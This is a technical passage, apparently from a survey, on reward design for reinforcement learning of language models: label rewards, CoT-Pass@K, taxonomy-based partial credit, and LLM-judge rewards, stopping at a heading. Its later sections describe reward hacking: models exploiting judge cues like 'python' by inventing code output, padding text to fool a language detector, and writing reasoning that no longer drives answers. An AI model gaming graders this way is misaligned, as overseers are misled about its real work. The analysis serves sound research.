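The limit is on how much information a score can carry, not on how much a model can improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this point about choosing between finished training runs, where one bit is enough to pick a perfect candidate over a poor one. Training also accumulates many scores. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 512 responses in each of 10,400 steps, which gave about 5.3 million scores.

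Rewarding only the final answer provides little or no signal on problems the model almost never solves. Chen and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics and followed the problems that each one initially solved less than 10% of the time. Between 24% and 47% of these never had a correct rollout during training. The rest had at least one, but roughly half of those were still solved less than 10% of the time at the end. Supplying more correct rollouts didn't help.

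### Why reasoning can improve anyway

The formula gives the share of rewarded rollouts that are sound. Even when that share is low, training can favour sound reasoning, because unsound rollouts are penalised when their answers are wrong. This happens in the yes/no example, where two-thirds of the rewards go to unsound rollouts. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.49, so a right answer has an advantage of +0.82 and a wrong one −1.22. Sound rollouts always get +0.82, while unsound ones get each value half the time, for an average of −0.20.

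Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of this for large groups. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The expected advantages are

sound: (1 − s)(α − g)/σ

unsound: −s(α − g)/σ

The theorem assumes that α is greater than g, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. It also treats all unsound reasoning as one class with one success rate. But training favors any kind of reasoning that succeeds more often than the group's average. In the example, a shortcut that is right 90% of the time would have an average advantage of +0.61, not far below that of sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues accept that training could reinforce a bias from pretraining that happens to produce right answers.

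They also tested the idea on trained models. The usual measure in this debate is Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled responses has the right answer. Yue and colleagues had found in 2025 that trained models win when K is small, but that the models they started from catch up and overtake them when K is large. They concluded that training only makes existing lines of reasoning more likely and adds no new ones. Wen and colleagues suspected that the untrained models were catching up through lucky answers, so they proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if a judge also approves its reasoning (CoT stands for chain of thought). If D of G responses pass both checks,

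CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Pass@K is the same formula with D replaced by the number of right answers. If 4 of 64 responses have the right answer but only 1 reasons soundly, Pass@16 is 69% and CoT-Pass@16 is 25%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by rewarding only the final answer. An eight-billion-parameter judge model checked each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 on CoT-Pass@K, which requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, although the base model caught up on plain Pass@K. The difference was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on a fifth, which has many physics problems.

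They then repeated the training and tracked how the reasoning changed. The share of correct answers whose reasoning the judge approved rose from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, so the label provided little further training signal on those questions, even though the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial share of the responses.

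All of this depends on the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) damaged 720 correct solutions in controlled ways and counted how many of the damaged solutions each of three judges approved.

| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Wen and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle altered | 93% | 98% | 92% |
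| Only the final answer altered | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge's approval rate, and deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered approval by only 3 to 8 points. The two newer judges mainly checked whether the final answer was right and agreed with the text before it, while the original judge also accepted most wrong answers. The deletion result is stronger evidence that the judges overlook flawed reasoning, because one altered number could pass as a slip, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand that every altered number mattered to later steps.

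CoT-Pass@K also adds little for recent models. At K = 64, Pass@K exceeded it by an average of 19.7 points for models from the Qwen2.5 generation and 4.1 points for newer ones. So the judges do reject some of the older models' solutions, and Wen and colleagues' comparison probably picks up a real difference, but the audit gives little reason to assume that the difference is in the soundness of the logic.

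Other replies to Yue and colleagues do not use a judge. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training but lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Pass@K can therefore fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to Yue and colleagues' view. It finds that training changes the distribution of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors.

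The best direct evidence of sound reasoning under a label reward comes from logic problems, where each step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) audited 1,768 correct rollouts from a model trained only on final answers. Of about 89,000 asserted steps, 94.6% were logically entailed, and in 89.4% of rollouts the final answer followed from the preceding steps. A model trained on correct proofs scored 98.2% and 97.7% on the same measures. The audit covers the model only after training, so it shows that a label reward is compatible with mostly sound reasoning but doesn't measure how much training improved that reasoning.

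### What happens to reasoning under answer-only training

Studies that measure reasoning before and after training report less favourable results. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks. To test whether the model uses the reasoning it writes, they cut that reasoning short at different points and checked whether its answer changed. They also checked whether another model, given only the reasoning, could reach the same answer as when it was given the question too.

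The first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both were low after training, a model trained to answer without reasoning improved about as much. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct, but a falling score on the first means the written steps are less related to the answer.

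Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, found a sharper decline in chess. They first used SFT to teach two eight-billion-parameter models to analyse candidate moves, estimate each one's chance of winning and then choose. Rewarding only the chosen move then raised the share of best moves from about 21% to about 54% in both models. But the models followed their own analysis less often. One went from choosing its highest-rated move in 96% of positions to 72%, and the other from 98% to 31%.

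The chess reward was an estimated probability of winning, from 0 to 1, so it wasn't a pure label reward. The models had also learned almost perfect consistency from artificial examples before the experiment started, so their consistency could hardly improve. A second experiment, on grade-school mathematics, did reward only the final answer. Accuracy rose from 45% to 76%, while the share of responses whose answer matched their reasoning fell from 82% to 62%. The arithmetic within the steps improved slightly, from 64% to 66% correct, although the paper's abstract says it got worse.

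Two smaller findings are consistent with this. One model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) stopped writing any reasoning partway through training and still received rewards. Palandye and colleagues report that the share of valid reasoning fell from 56% to 40%, but on 45 questions that is a difference of about seven responses, which could be chance.

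The term α − g in Wen and colleagues' theorem helps to reconcile these findings. If a model can get the answer without using its written reasoning, sound and unsound reasoning lead to the right answer equally often. α then equals g, and the label does not favour sound reasoning, so the text can drift. When the answer depends on the written steps, the label strongly favours sound ones. Chen and colleagues saw both effects in one training run. They had a judge rate the reasoning in correct rollouts, and its quality rose substantially on the hard problems the model learned to solve but stayed low on many of those it never learned.

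### When a label is enough

A label works well as a reward when faulty reasoning is rarely rewarded, which requires g to be small compared with s. The easiest way to lower g is to enlarge the answer space, for example by asking for a number instead of offering options. Taşaltı and colleagues did this with 166 multiple-choice exam questions before using them to evaluate models.

The checker matters just as much, because software tests that miss bugs raise g, as guessable answers do, and an answer key that rejects valid answers lowers α. DAPO-Qwen-32B was trained only on problems with whole-number answers, which are easy to match and hard to guess.

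A large answer space does not help if the model remembers the answers. Problems written after the model's pretraining cutoff are safer. Developers can also estimate the risk before training by having the model answer without reasoning, as Mang and colleagues did. A high success rate suggests that the label will reward recall.

The starting model has to succeed sometimes, and for the right reasons. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove in a simplified setting that training strengthens a step only if taking it raises the chance of final success. A weak model may take the right first step and then fail anyway, so the step earns no credit. SFT can help. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a small amount of SFT on good reasoning raised both of their measures, which kept rising during reinforcement learning.

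Even under good conditions, a label is enough only if the user needs just the answer. In an olympiad proof the user needs the argument, and a solution can reach the right answer with gaps in it. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) therefore rewards correct answers first, while the model is learning to search for solutions, and then switches to a judge of proof quality. The judge takes more compute, and there is more risk that the model exploits the judge's mistakes.

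## Partial credit from a taxonomy of labels

A label reward gives zero to every wrong answer, even if it was close. Many sets of labels, such as those for software weaknesses, animal species and patents, already form a tree that a developer can use to give partial credit. This hierarchical-label reward still checks only labels, so a short program can compute it. Whether the extra detail improves training depends on how often the model already succeeds and on what the tree adds to the final answer.

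### Three ways to score a near miss

Patents make a convenient example because their labels all have the same depth. The International Patent Classification has lettered sections, which divide into classes and then subclasses. *Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification* (Jiang, Sun and Goetz, 2025) trained models to sort patents into 500 subclasses. One of the patents describes a circuit that generates clock signals, and it belongs in section H (electricity), class H03 (electronic circuitry) and subclass H03L (control of electronic oscillations or pulses).

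One way to use the tree is to accept close relatives as correct. If c is the true label and ĉ is the model's answer,

R = 1 if ĉ is c or the parent of c, and 0 otherwise

Another is to subtract a penalty that grows with distance:

R = 1 − d(ĉ, c)/d_max

Here d is the number of branches between the two labels in the tree, and d_max is the largest possible number. A developer can also reward each level separately:

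R = w₁·[level 1 right] + w₂·[level 2 right] + …

Each bracket is 1 if the model got that level right and 0 if not, and the weights add up to 1. Jiang and colleagues set each weight in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels at that level. With 8 sections, 117 classes and 500 subclasses, the weights are 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48.

The table applies the three formulas to five possible answers for the clock circuit.

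| Answer | Relation to H03L | Parent accepted | Distance | Level by level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H03L | Exact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H03 | Right class, no subclass given | 1 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| H03K | Right class, wrong subclass | 0 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| H04L | Right section only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| A01C | Wrong section | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accepting the parent label changes which answers pass but leaves only two possible scores, so GRPO still can't rank the failures. Li and colleagues' prediction reward works this way, and their model collapsed into answering "safe" under it. The other two formulas rank the failures, so they can provide a signal even when every answer in a group is wrong.

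Logarithmic weights give more credit to the lower levels, which are harder. They also count some information twice, because a correct class implies a correct section. Weights based only on what each level adds would be about 0.33 for the section, 0.43 for the class and 0.23 for the subclass, which would move much of the credit from the subclass to the section.

### Rewarding each level

Von Klinski and Schall (2026), in *TaxonRL*, used level-by-level rewards to train a model with seven billion parameters to compare photographs of birds. The model sees two birds, names the order, family and genus of each, and then gives a probability that they belong to the same species. The reward is

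R = 0.4 r_format + 0.3 r_answer + 0.3 r_levels

The format term is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 if not. The levels term is the share of levels that the model got right. For the answer, the formula is

r_answer = y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)

where y is 1 for a matching pair and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the model's stated probability. A confident right answer scores close to 0 and a confident wrong one scores far below it. (The paper prints this formula with the opposite sign, which would reward confident mistakes, so the sign is presumably a misprint.)

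The comparison includes a GRPO run without the levels term and another in which the model outputs only "same" or "different" at each level, without naming the groups. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

| Training | All pairs | Look-alikes from distant groups | Same genus, different species | Same species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 51.4 | 41.5 | 86.8 |
| SFT only | 72.8 | 52.9 | 43.8 | 85.7 |
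| GRPO, final answer only | 89.8 | 72.1 | 89.6 | 83.7 |
| GRPO, same/different at each level | 91.1 | 77.9 | 89.6 | 83.7 |
| GRPO, names at each level | 91.7 | 79.4 | 91.7 | 83.7 |

Most of the improvement came from GRPO, and the taxonomy added 1.9 points. The test set has about 475 pairs, so 1.9 points is about nine pairs, and the 0.6-point difference between naming groups and saying "same" or "different" is about three pairs. The gain on look-alikes is larger as a percentage, but judging from the figures, that category has about 70 pairs, so the gain would be about five.

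The taxonomy reward also made responses longer, averaging 319 tokens against 121 for GRPO on the final answer. Length alone isn't enough to do well, because the SFT model wrote 351 tokens and did much worse. But von Klinski and Schall did not train a model that had to state each level without credit for accuracy, so the benefit could come partly from writing out the comparison.

The paper also reports results for fungi, but the figures in its text and table differ. In the text, accuracy is 70.2% for the original model, 82.9% for GRPO on the final answer and 86.9% with taxonomy rewards. In the table, the figures are 74.4%, 81.8% and 88.2%. According to the table, the whole gain from the taxonomy came from pairs of the same species, where accuracy rose from 77.4% to 91.2%. Accuracy fell by two points or less in every other category, so the model may have become somewhat more likely to answer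 "same".

The gains were larger when the task was to recognise individual animals. For gorillas, the intermediate labels were classes of age and sex, such as "silverback" or "infant", and accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.2%. For chimpanzees, the labels were age groups, and accuracy rose from 78.6% to 87.4%. These tests use many pairs but few animals (about 16 gorillas, if the split puts 15% of the individuals in the test set). Age and sex do not form a taxonomy of individuals, so the gains may come from giving credit for relevant facts, whether or not those facts form a taxonomy.

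Jiang and colleagues found almost no difference on patents between their weighted reward, which credits each level of the taxonomy, and one that checks only the subclass. On US patents, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 59.9% accuracy with the weighted reward and 59.7% with the subclass-only reward, while a Llama model reached 59.0% and 59.3%. On European patents, the subclass-only reward was slightly ahead for both models. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

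The levels may help with birds but not with patents because naming the genus tests something that a correct "same species" answer doesn't, while a correct patent subclass already implies the right class and section. The extra patent levels therefore only distinguish among wrong answers. "Same species" is also easy to guess, as in the previous section's yes/no example, and the genus is much harder to get right by luck. The patent model was also doing well before GRPO, with 46.4% of subclasses right, so a pass/fail score probably already separated the rollouts in many groups.

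### Penalizing distance

Adnan, Srun and Kuhn (2026), in *From Evaluation to Optimisation*, applied a distance-based reward to software weaknesses. Their model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, reads a Python function and names the CWE type of its flaw. The reward is

R = 1 − P(ĉ, c)/P_max

where P is the ALPHA penalty, a measure that Adnan and Kuhn had developed earlier to evaluate vulnerability detectors. It grows with distance in the CWE tree, and it is harsher on answers that are too general than on answers that are too specific, because a vague diagnosis gives less help to whoever repairs the code.

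The original model's penalties on 342 functions from the SVEN dataset totaled 753.2, or about 2.2 per function. Training it using GRPO with default settings on only 121 functions lowered the total to 690.6. The best of 17 GRPO checkpoints reached 543.1, comparable to the 574.7 of a model more than four times larger.

The score of 543.1 is optimistic because Adnan and colleagues chose that checkpoint by its performance on SVEN, the test set. One more pass through the training data would have worsened the score to 642.1. The default result was not selected this way, but it is only 1.6 standard deviations below the original model's average over repeated runs. Fourteen of the 17 checkpoints beat the original model, which is stronger evidence that training helped, although several are later stages of the same run. The exceptions were two runs that began from an SFT model and one trained on data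 full of weakness types that SVEN does not contain.

These results don't show that the taxonomy helped, because Adnan and colleagues did not run GRPO with a pass/fail reward for comparison. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from reinforcement learning in general. The test also uses the same penalty as the reward, so the total penalty can fall when wrong answers move closer to the correct label, even if no more answers are exactly right.

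#### The same penalty as a supervised loss

The original proposal was to use the ALPHA penalty in supervised training, and Adnan and colleagues tried that too. They added a classifier that gives a probability p(v) to each of 69 CWE types. Its extra loss is the expected penalty,

L = Σ p(v) P(v, c)/P_max

In training, the ALPHA loss pushes up the raw score behind the true type's probability with strength p(c)·L, where p(c) is that probability and L is the classifier's expected penalty. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, pushes with strength 1 − p(c). If p(c) is 1% and L is 0.8, the push is 0.008 from the ALPHA loss and 0.99 from cross-entropy. The ALPHA loss therefore barely corrects a classifier that is confidently wrong, so it can't replace cross-entropy.

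Adnan and colleagues argue that GRPO avoids this problem because its update for a correct answer is large when the answer was improbable. This is true of a single update, but the model rarely samples an improbable answer, and on average the two effects cancel. Averaged over all samples, the basic reinforcement-learning update follows the gradient of the expected reward, which is the gradient of the ALPHA loss with its sign reversed. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps. With a pass/fail reward, groups of eight and a 1% probability of a correct answer, it roughly triples the average update, but about 92% of groups still contain no correct answer.

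The fading gradient also can't explain most of the classifier's failure, because cross-entropy alone failed too. With or without the ALPHA loss, the classifiers had total penalties between 2,123.5 and 3,063.1 on SVEN, roughly three to four times the original model's. They could choose only from the 69 types in their training data, while GRPO left the model free to name any type, including those it knew from pretraining. The training data had only two examples of SQL injection, the flaw in 54% of SVEN's functions. On 36 held-out functions from the training dataset, the classifier beat the original model, but adding the ALPHA loss to cross-entropy reduced the total penalty only from 145.2 to 141.6.

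The SFT model was also a poor starting point for GRPO, which ended at 1,450.5 when it started from the SFT model and at 690.6 when it started from the original model. Adnan and colleagues attribute this to the SFT model's bias towards SQL injection. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the result, since such a bias should help on a test set where more than half of the flaws are SQL injections.

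### Whether more score values help by themselves

A graded reward has more possible values than a pass/fail one, and two studies have tested how much the number of values matters. Both vary how finely the reward grades a wrong answer, though neither uses a taxonomy of labels.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained models to call software tools. A call consists of a tool's name, the names of its parameters and a value for each. Their most detailed reward adds up three scores:

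- the number of tool names that the correct and predicted calls share, divided by the number in either;
- the same ratio for parameter names, computed for each required call;
- the number of correct parameter values.

The program then rescales the total to run from −3 to 3. Suppose the model should request the temperature in Paris in Celsius from a weather tool, but requests it in Fahrenheit. The response earns one point each for the tool name, the parameter names and the city, out of a possible four, so its reward is +1.5. The coarsest version of the reward requires an exact match, so it gives this response −3.

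Two intermediate versions require exact matches on parts of the call. The table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use.

| Model | Before training | Most detailed | Names must match exactly | All parameters must match exactly | Whole call must match exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% | 46.2% | 40.7% | 37.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 44.1% | 39.8% | 38.6% | 36.0% |
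| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 53.0% | 52.1% | 51.4% | 51.4% |

The two weaker models improved much more with the detailed reward, but in different ways. On one of the benchmark's standard sets of calls, Llama scored 74.4% with the most detailed reward and 52.0% with the coarsest. The smallest Qwen model scored about the same with both (78.0% and 76.4%). Its overall gain came largely from recognising when no available tool was relevant, where it scored 56.4% with the detailed reward and 12.2% with the coarsest.

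Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* that a finer-grained reward had almost no effect on accuracy. Their model reads an instruction and clicks on the matching button or icon in a screenshot. The reward depends on how far inside or outside the target the click lands, rounded to a fixed number of values between −1 and 1. Average accuracy was 65.1% with two values, 65.2% with four, 65.2% with six and 64.8% with eight.

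In the same project, a continuous reward gave weak training signals and worked less well than pass/fail. It divided the size of a miss by the largest possible miss on the screen, so a click just outside a small icon scored almost as much as a hit. About half of the model's errors were such near misses. The training algorithm also compared rewards without dividing by their standard deviation, which probably left the differences too small to be useful.

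The difference between the two studies probably has a lot to do with where training began. Qian and colleagues started from models without special training in tool use and sampled only four responses per prompt. If every prompt had a success rate of 19.4%, the smallest model's initial score on the benchmark, all four responses would fail about 42% of the time. Feizi and colleagues started from a model that had already learned from 700,000 examples and sampled eight responses per prompt. At a success rate of 65%, only about 3% of groups would be all right or all wrong. Both figures are too low because real prompts vary in difficulty, but Qian and colleagues clearly had more groups where only partial credit could provide a learning signal. Their strongest model also gained the least from partial credit.

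The extra reward values also carry different information for tool calls and for clicks. A model can learn to choose the right tool before it learns to fill in the parameters, so separate credit for each part rewards real progress. Clicking 50 pixels from a button instead of 100 is not a separate skill in that sense, and both clicks fail.

Partial credit also helped in a task where complete success is rare. In *From Codebase to Culprit (C2C)*, Garg, Yang-Smith and colleagues (2026) trained three small ranking networks, not a language model, to find the file, the function and finally the line that contains a bug. Each level earns credit only if the levels above it are right. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct line, so 1 means the correct line always comes first. On a Java project, the score was 0.29 with credit at each level and 0.24 when only a completely correct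 answer earned credit. On Python projects, the scores were 0.10 and 0. The two test sets contain only 33 and 40 bug reports, and the graded reward also gave credit for ranking the right item second or third, so crediting each level may not explain all of the difference.

### When a vague answer earns more

Partial credit can train a model to give vague answers. Suppose the exact type of flaw earns 1, its parent category earns 0.5 and everything else earns 0. If a model's answer has a 40% chance of being right when it names the type and a 90% chance when it names the parent, naming the type earns 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 on average and naming the parent earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Over many similar problems, training will favour the parent. GRPO can strengthen this effect, because when every other answer in a group scores 0, it gives a partly correct answer the same advantage as it would give a fully correct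 one.

In this example, answering with the parent label earns more on average than naming the type whenever the parent's reward is above 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44. Giving the parent full credit makes the problem worse, because answering with the parent then earns 0.90 on average, while naming the type still earns 0.40.

Distance rewards treat the same choice differently because a wrong type under the right parent also gets some credit. Let u be the cost of leaving out one level of detail, and s the cost of adding one wrong level. Compared with stopping at the parent, naming a type saves u if it is right and costs s if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the type is right, naming it is worthwhile when p·u > (1 − p)·s, or

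p > s/(s + u)

If a missing level and a wrong level carry the same penalty, as they do when the penalty counts branches, the model earns a higher expected reward by naming the type only if it is more than 50% sure of it. At 40% it does better by stopping at the parent, regardless of how confident it is in the parent. If a missing level is penalized twice as much as a wrong one, the threshold drops to one in three, so at 40% the model should name the type. The ALPHA penalty also lowers the threshold, because it treats general answers more harshly.

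Level-by-level rewards do not penalize a wrong extra level, so s is zero and a guess is always worth making. In the clock circuit example, H03 and H03K both score 0.52, so guessing a subclass can only raise the score. In the vulnerability example, if the right parent is worth 0.5 and the exact type adds 0.5, naming the type has an expected score of 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, compared with 0.45 for naming the parent. These rewards remove the incentive to be vague but encourage false precision.

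The right balance depends on who uses the answer. A program that repairs code automatically may need a specific type to try, even if it is often wrong. A human reviewer may prefer "some kind of memory error" to a specific answer that is wrong. Developers can require answers at a fixed depth in the tree, as Jiang and colleagues do, but this is harder with CWE types because they sit at different depths.

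### When the tree is a poor guide

A taxonomy reward gives more credit to labels closer to the correct one in the tree, but a closer label isn't always a less serious mistake. Jiang and colleagues describe a patent whose claims cover DNA constructs as well as plants and seeds. The correct label is A01H, but the model focused on the DNA and chose C12N. The two labels are in different sections, so the answer earns nothing. In another case, the model mistook a piston-engine component for a complete gas-turbine plant and chose F02C instead of F02M. That answer earns 0.52, although the model arguably misunderstood the invention more seriously.

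The same thing can happen when a software flaw has several reasonable names in separate parts of the CWE tree. A graded reward can score a defensible name below a clearly wrong one that is closer to the stored label, so GRPO may train the model away from the better answer. Storing every acceptable label and scoring the response against the closest one would reduce this, but someone has to decide which labels are acceptable.

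### Right labels for the wrong reasons

A taxonomy reward doesn't check why the model chose its labels, no matter how many levels it covers. Partial credit can also reward lucky guesses more often, because the broader levels have fewer options. A blind guess among the eight patent sections is right one time in eight, compared with one in 500 for subclasses. Jiang and colleagues' weights reduce this problem because the section's weight is only 0.16.

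On pairs of the same species, the bird model gave the right final answer 88.2% of the time but the right genus only 74.2% of the time, so at least 14% of these pairs had a correct answer and an incorrect genus. Some of those errors are harmless, because a model that gives both birds the same wrong genus can still conclude that they match. Accuracy on the taxonomic levels is closely related to accuracy on the final answer, and Von Klinski and Schall take this as evidence that the answers depend on the reasoning. But easy photographs would raise both accuracies even if the model ignored what it had written. A better test would be to change the named genus and see whether the final answer changes.

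The patent model's explanations seem better, but the taxonomy reward does not seem to be the reason. Jiang and colleagues checked the model's correctly classified outputs by hand and found that 94% to 95% of the explanations were right at each level. The full reward also included a small term that favoured responses of 128 to 384 tokens. When they removed this term, the Qwen model stopped explaining its choices and wrote only the three codes, yet its accuracy on US subclasses barely changed, from 59.9% to 59.7%.

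The quality of the explanations came at least partly from SFT. Before reinforcement learning, the models had learned from 6,000 explanations that GPT-5 wrote and people checked. When Jiang and colleagues left out the human check, the Llama model's accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.7%, but its explanations contained more factual errors and more claims that the patent text did not support.

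## Judging the explanation as a whole

None of the label rewards checks the explanation behind an answer. A reasoning reward does, but it depends on a judge that makes mistakes. Some of these mistakes only slow training, but others teach the model to write text that the judge wrongly accepts.

### From explanation to reward

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version. The judge gets grading instructions, the question, a reference answer and the response, and replies YES or NO, which a program converts to 1 or 0. In *VULPO*, the judge instead fills in a short form, giving a reason and choosing one of a few fixed options for each point it assesses. Only the chosen options affect the reward.

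Judges can also give finer scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used judges that rate a response from 0 to 9. The reward is the average of the ten scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 gives a reward of 7.4, so two responses that would both have received a 7 can get different rewards. Liu and colleagues also tried a judge that compares two responses at a time. A response's reward is then the share of the other responses in its group that it beats. With eight responses in a group, the judge has to compare 28 pairs instead of grading eight responses, and training took about six times as long.

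### Why a reference makes judging easier

Without a reference, a judge has to work out enough of the solution to notice what is wrong with the response. With one, it only has to compare two texts, checking whether the explanation includes the points in the reference, such as a function's failure to check the length of its input. This is why GPT-OSS-120B could grade vulnerability reports almost perfectly although it found few of the flaws by itself.

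*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, describes a judge that graded without a reference. It rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A judge like this would become less accurate as training improved the model.

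Grading against a reference introduces its own errors, because the reference usually describes only one acceptable answer. A response that identifies a real flaw other than the recorded one fails, however good its explanation.

### How judge errors change training

Suppose a judge passes bad explanations at rate a and fails good ones at rate b, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A good explanation then earns 1 − b on average, and a bad one earns a. The gap between them is

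J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

A perfect judge has J = 1, and one that ignores the response has J = 0. For a label reward, J is the term α − g in Wen and colleagues' theorem, and the bad explanations that pass are those that reach the right answer by luck. If unsound reasoning gets a yes/no label right half the time, the label reward has a J of at most 0.5.

If a share s of the rollouts have sound explanations, then by the theorem the average advantage is (1 − s)J/σ for sound explanations and −sJ/σ for unsound ones. The judge's errors also change σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, because σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a is the pass rate.

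For example, if s = 0.2, a = 0.15 and b = 0.05, then J is 0.8, the pass rate is 0.31 and σ is 0.46. The difference between the two average advantages is 0.8/0.46 = 1.73, compared with 2.5 for a perfect judge. About 39% of the passes go to unsound explanations, but training still moves the model in the right direction, at roughly 70% of the speed it would with a perfect judge.

This assumes the errors are random. Now suppose the judge has the same error rates, but the bad explanations it passes are exactly those that open with a certain confident phrase. These explanations make up 12% of all rollouts. The table compares the average advantages.

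| Rollouts | Perfect judge | Random errors | Errors tied to the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (20%) | +2.00 | +1.38 | +1.38 |
| Unsound, with the phrase (12%) | −0.50 | −0.35 | +1.49 |
| Unsound, without the phrase (68%) | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.67 |

If the judge's errors are random, no kind of unsound explanation does better than another. If the judge instead passes every unsound explanation that contains the phrase, those explanations have a higher advantage on average than sound ones, which it sometimes fails. Training then makes the phrase more common, which raises a. Once more than 95% of unsound explanations contain the phrase, J is negative and the reward favours unsound explanations over sound ones.

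Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how J affects a whole training run. If p is the probability of a bad response and η is the learning rate, then under GRPO

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

The share of bad responses shrinks if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and grows if J is negative. In theory, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect grader, provided that training lasts long enough and some responses are good at the start. Rad and colleagues tested the theory by flipping rewards at random while training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python, and the direction of change reversed at J = 0, as predicted.

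Real training runs end before they reach the theory's limit. Gupta and Joshi report that the Python model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful fails and 14.6 when most were wrongful passes. Some models tolerate much more noise than others. In another study in the survey, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with rewards flipped on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, where J is still 0.4.

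#### Which cues a model learns

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker of arithmetic answers. Random errors mainly delayed learning. But when the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The model began writing Python-like code and inventing the output, rather than just inserting the word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct solutions, and accuracy levelled off below the normal result.

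To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate the average advantage that responses with a given cue would receive from a perfect checker. A common cue that goes with wrong answers tends to cause collapse, while one that goes with right answers causes a plateau, because every response soon passes, leaving nothing to learn from. Rare cues that go with wrong answers usually die out. Two judges with the same a and b can therefore have very different effects, and the one with fewer errors at the start can be worse to train against.

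Rejecting correct answers did less harm, even in an extreme case. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The OLMo model filled its responses with repeated English words, which caused the language-detection software to misidentify the language.

### VULPO: separate scores for verdict, place and cause

*VULPO* turns a judge's assessment of an explanation into a graded reward. It uses the same model, the same judge and the same kind of paired functions as Li and colleagues' experiment. Its reward has the same weights and nearly the same parts as their specification reward.

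The judge first decides whether the response finds the known flaw or, for a patched function, avoids reporting it. If not, the score r_out is −1 and the judge assesses nothing else. If so, r_out is +1, and the judge grades the place and the cause (on a patched function, the safeguard and why it works) as 1, 0.5 or 0. The total is

R = 0.4 r_out + [r_out = +1] × (0.2 r_place + 0.4 r_cause) + r_format

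where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and r_format is −0.2 for a badly formatted response and 0 for the rest. A wrong verdict scores −0.4. A right verdict scores 0.4 with nothing to support it, 0.7 with a partly right place and cause, and 1.0 with everything right.

The evidence for grading the cause comes from 6,560 responses that the much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528 gave when shown vulnerable functions. It called the function vulnerable in 5,527 of them, but by the paper's percentages only about 1,900 gave the right cause. As a check on whether the cause is right, the verdict has a J of about 0.22, compared with about 0.80 for the named CWE type. In the earlier sample from Qwen3-4B, however, the type check rejected most of the responses that had found the right cause, so how well a label indicates a correct explanation depends on the model.

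#### Giving hard cases more weight

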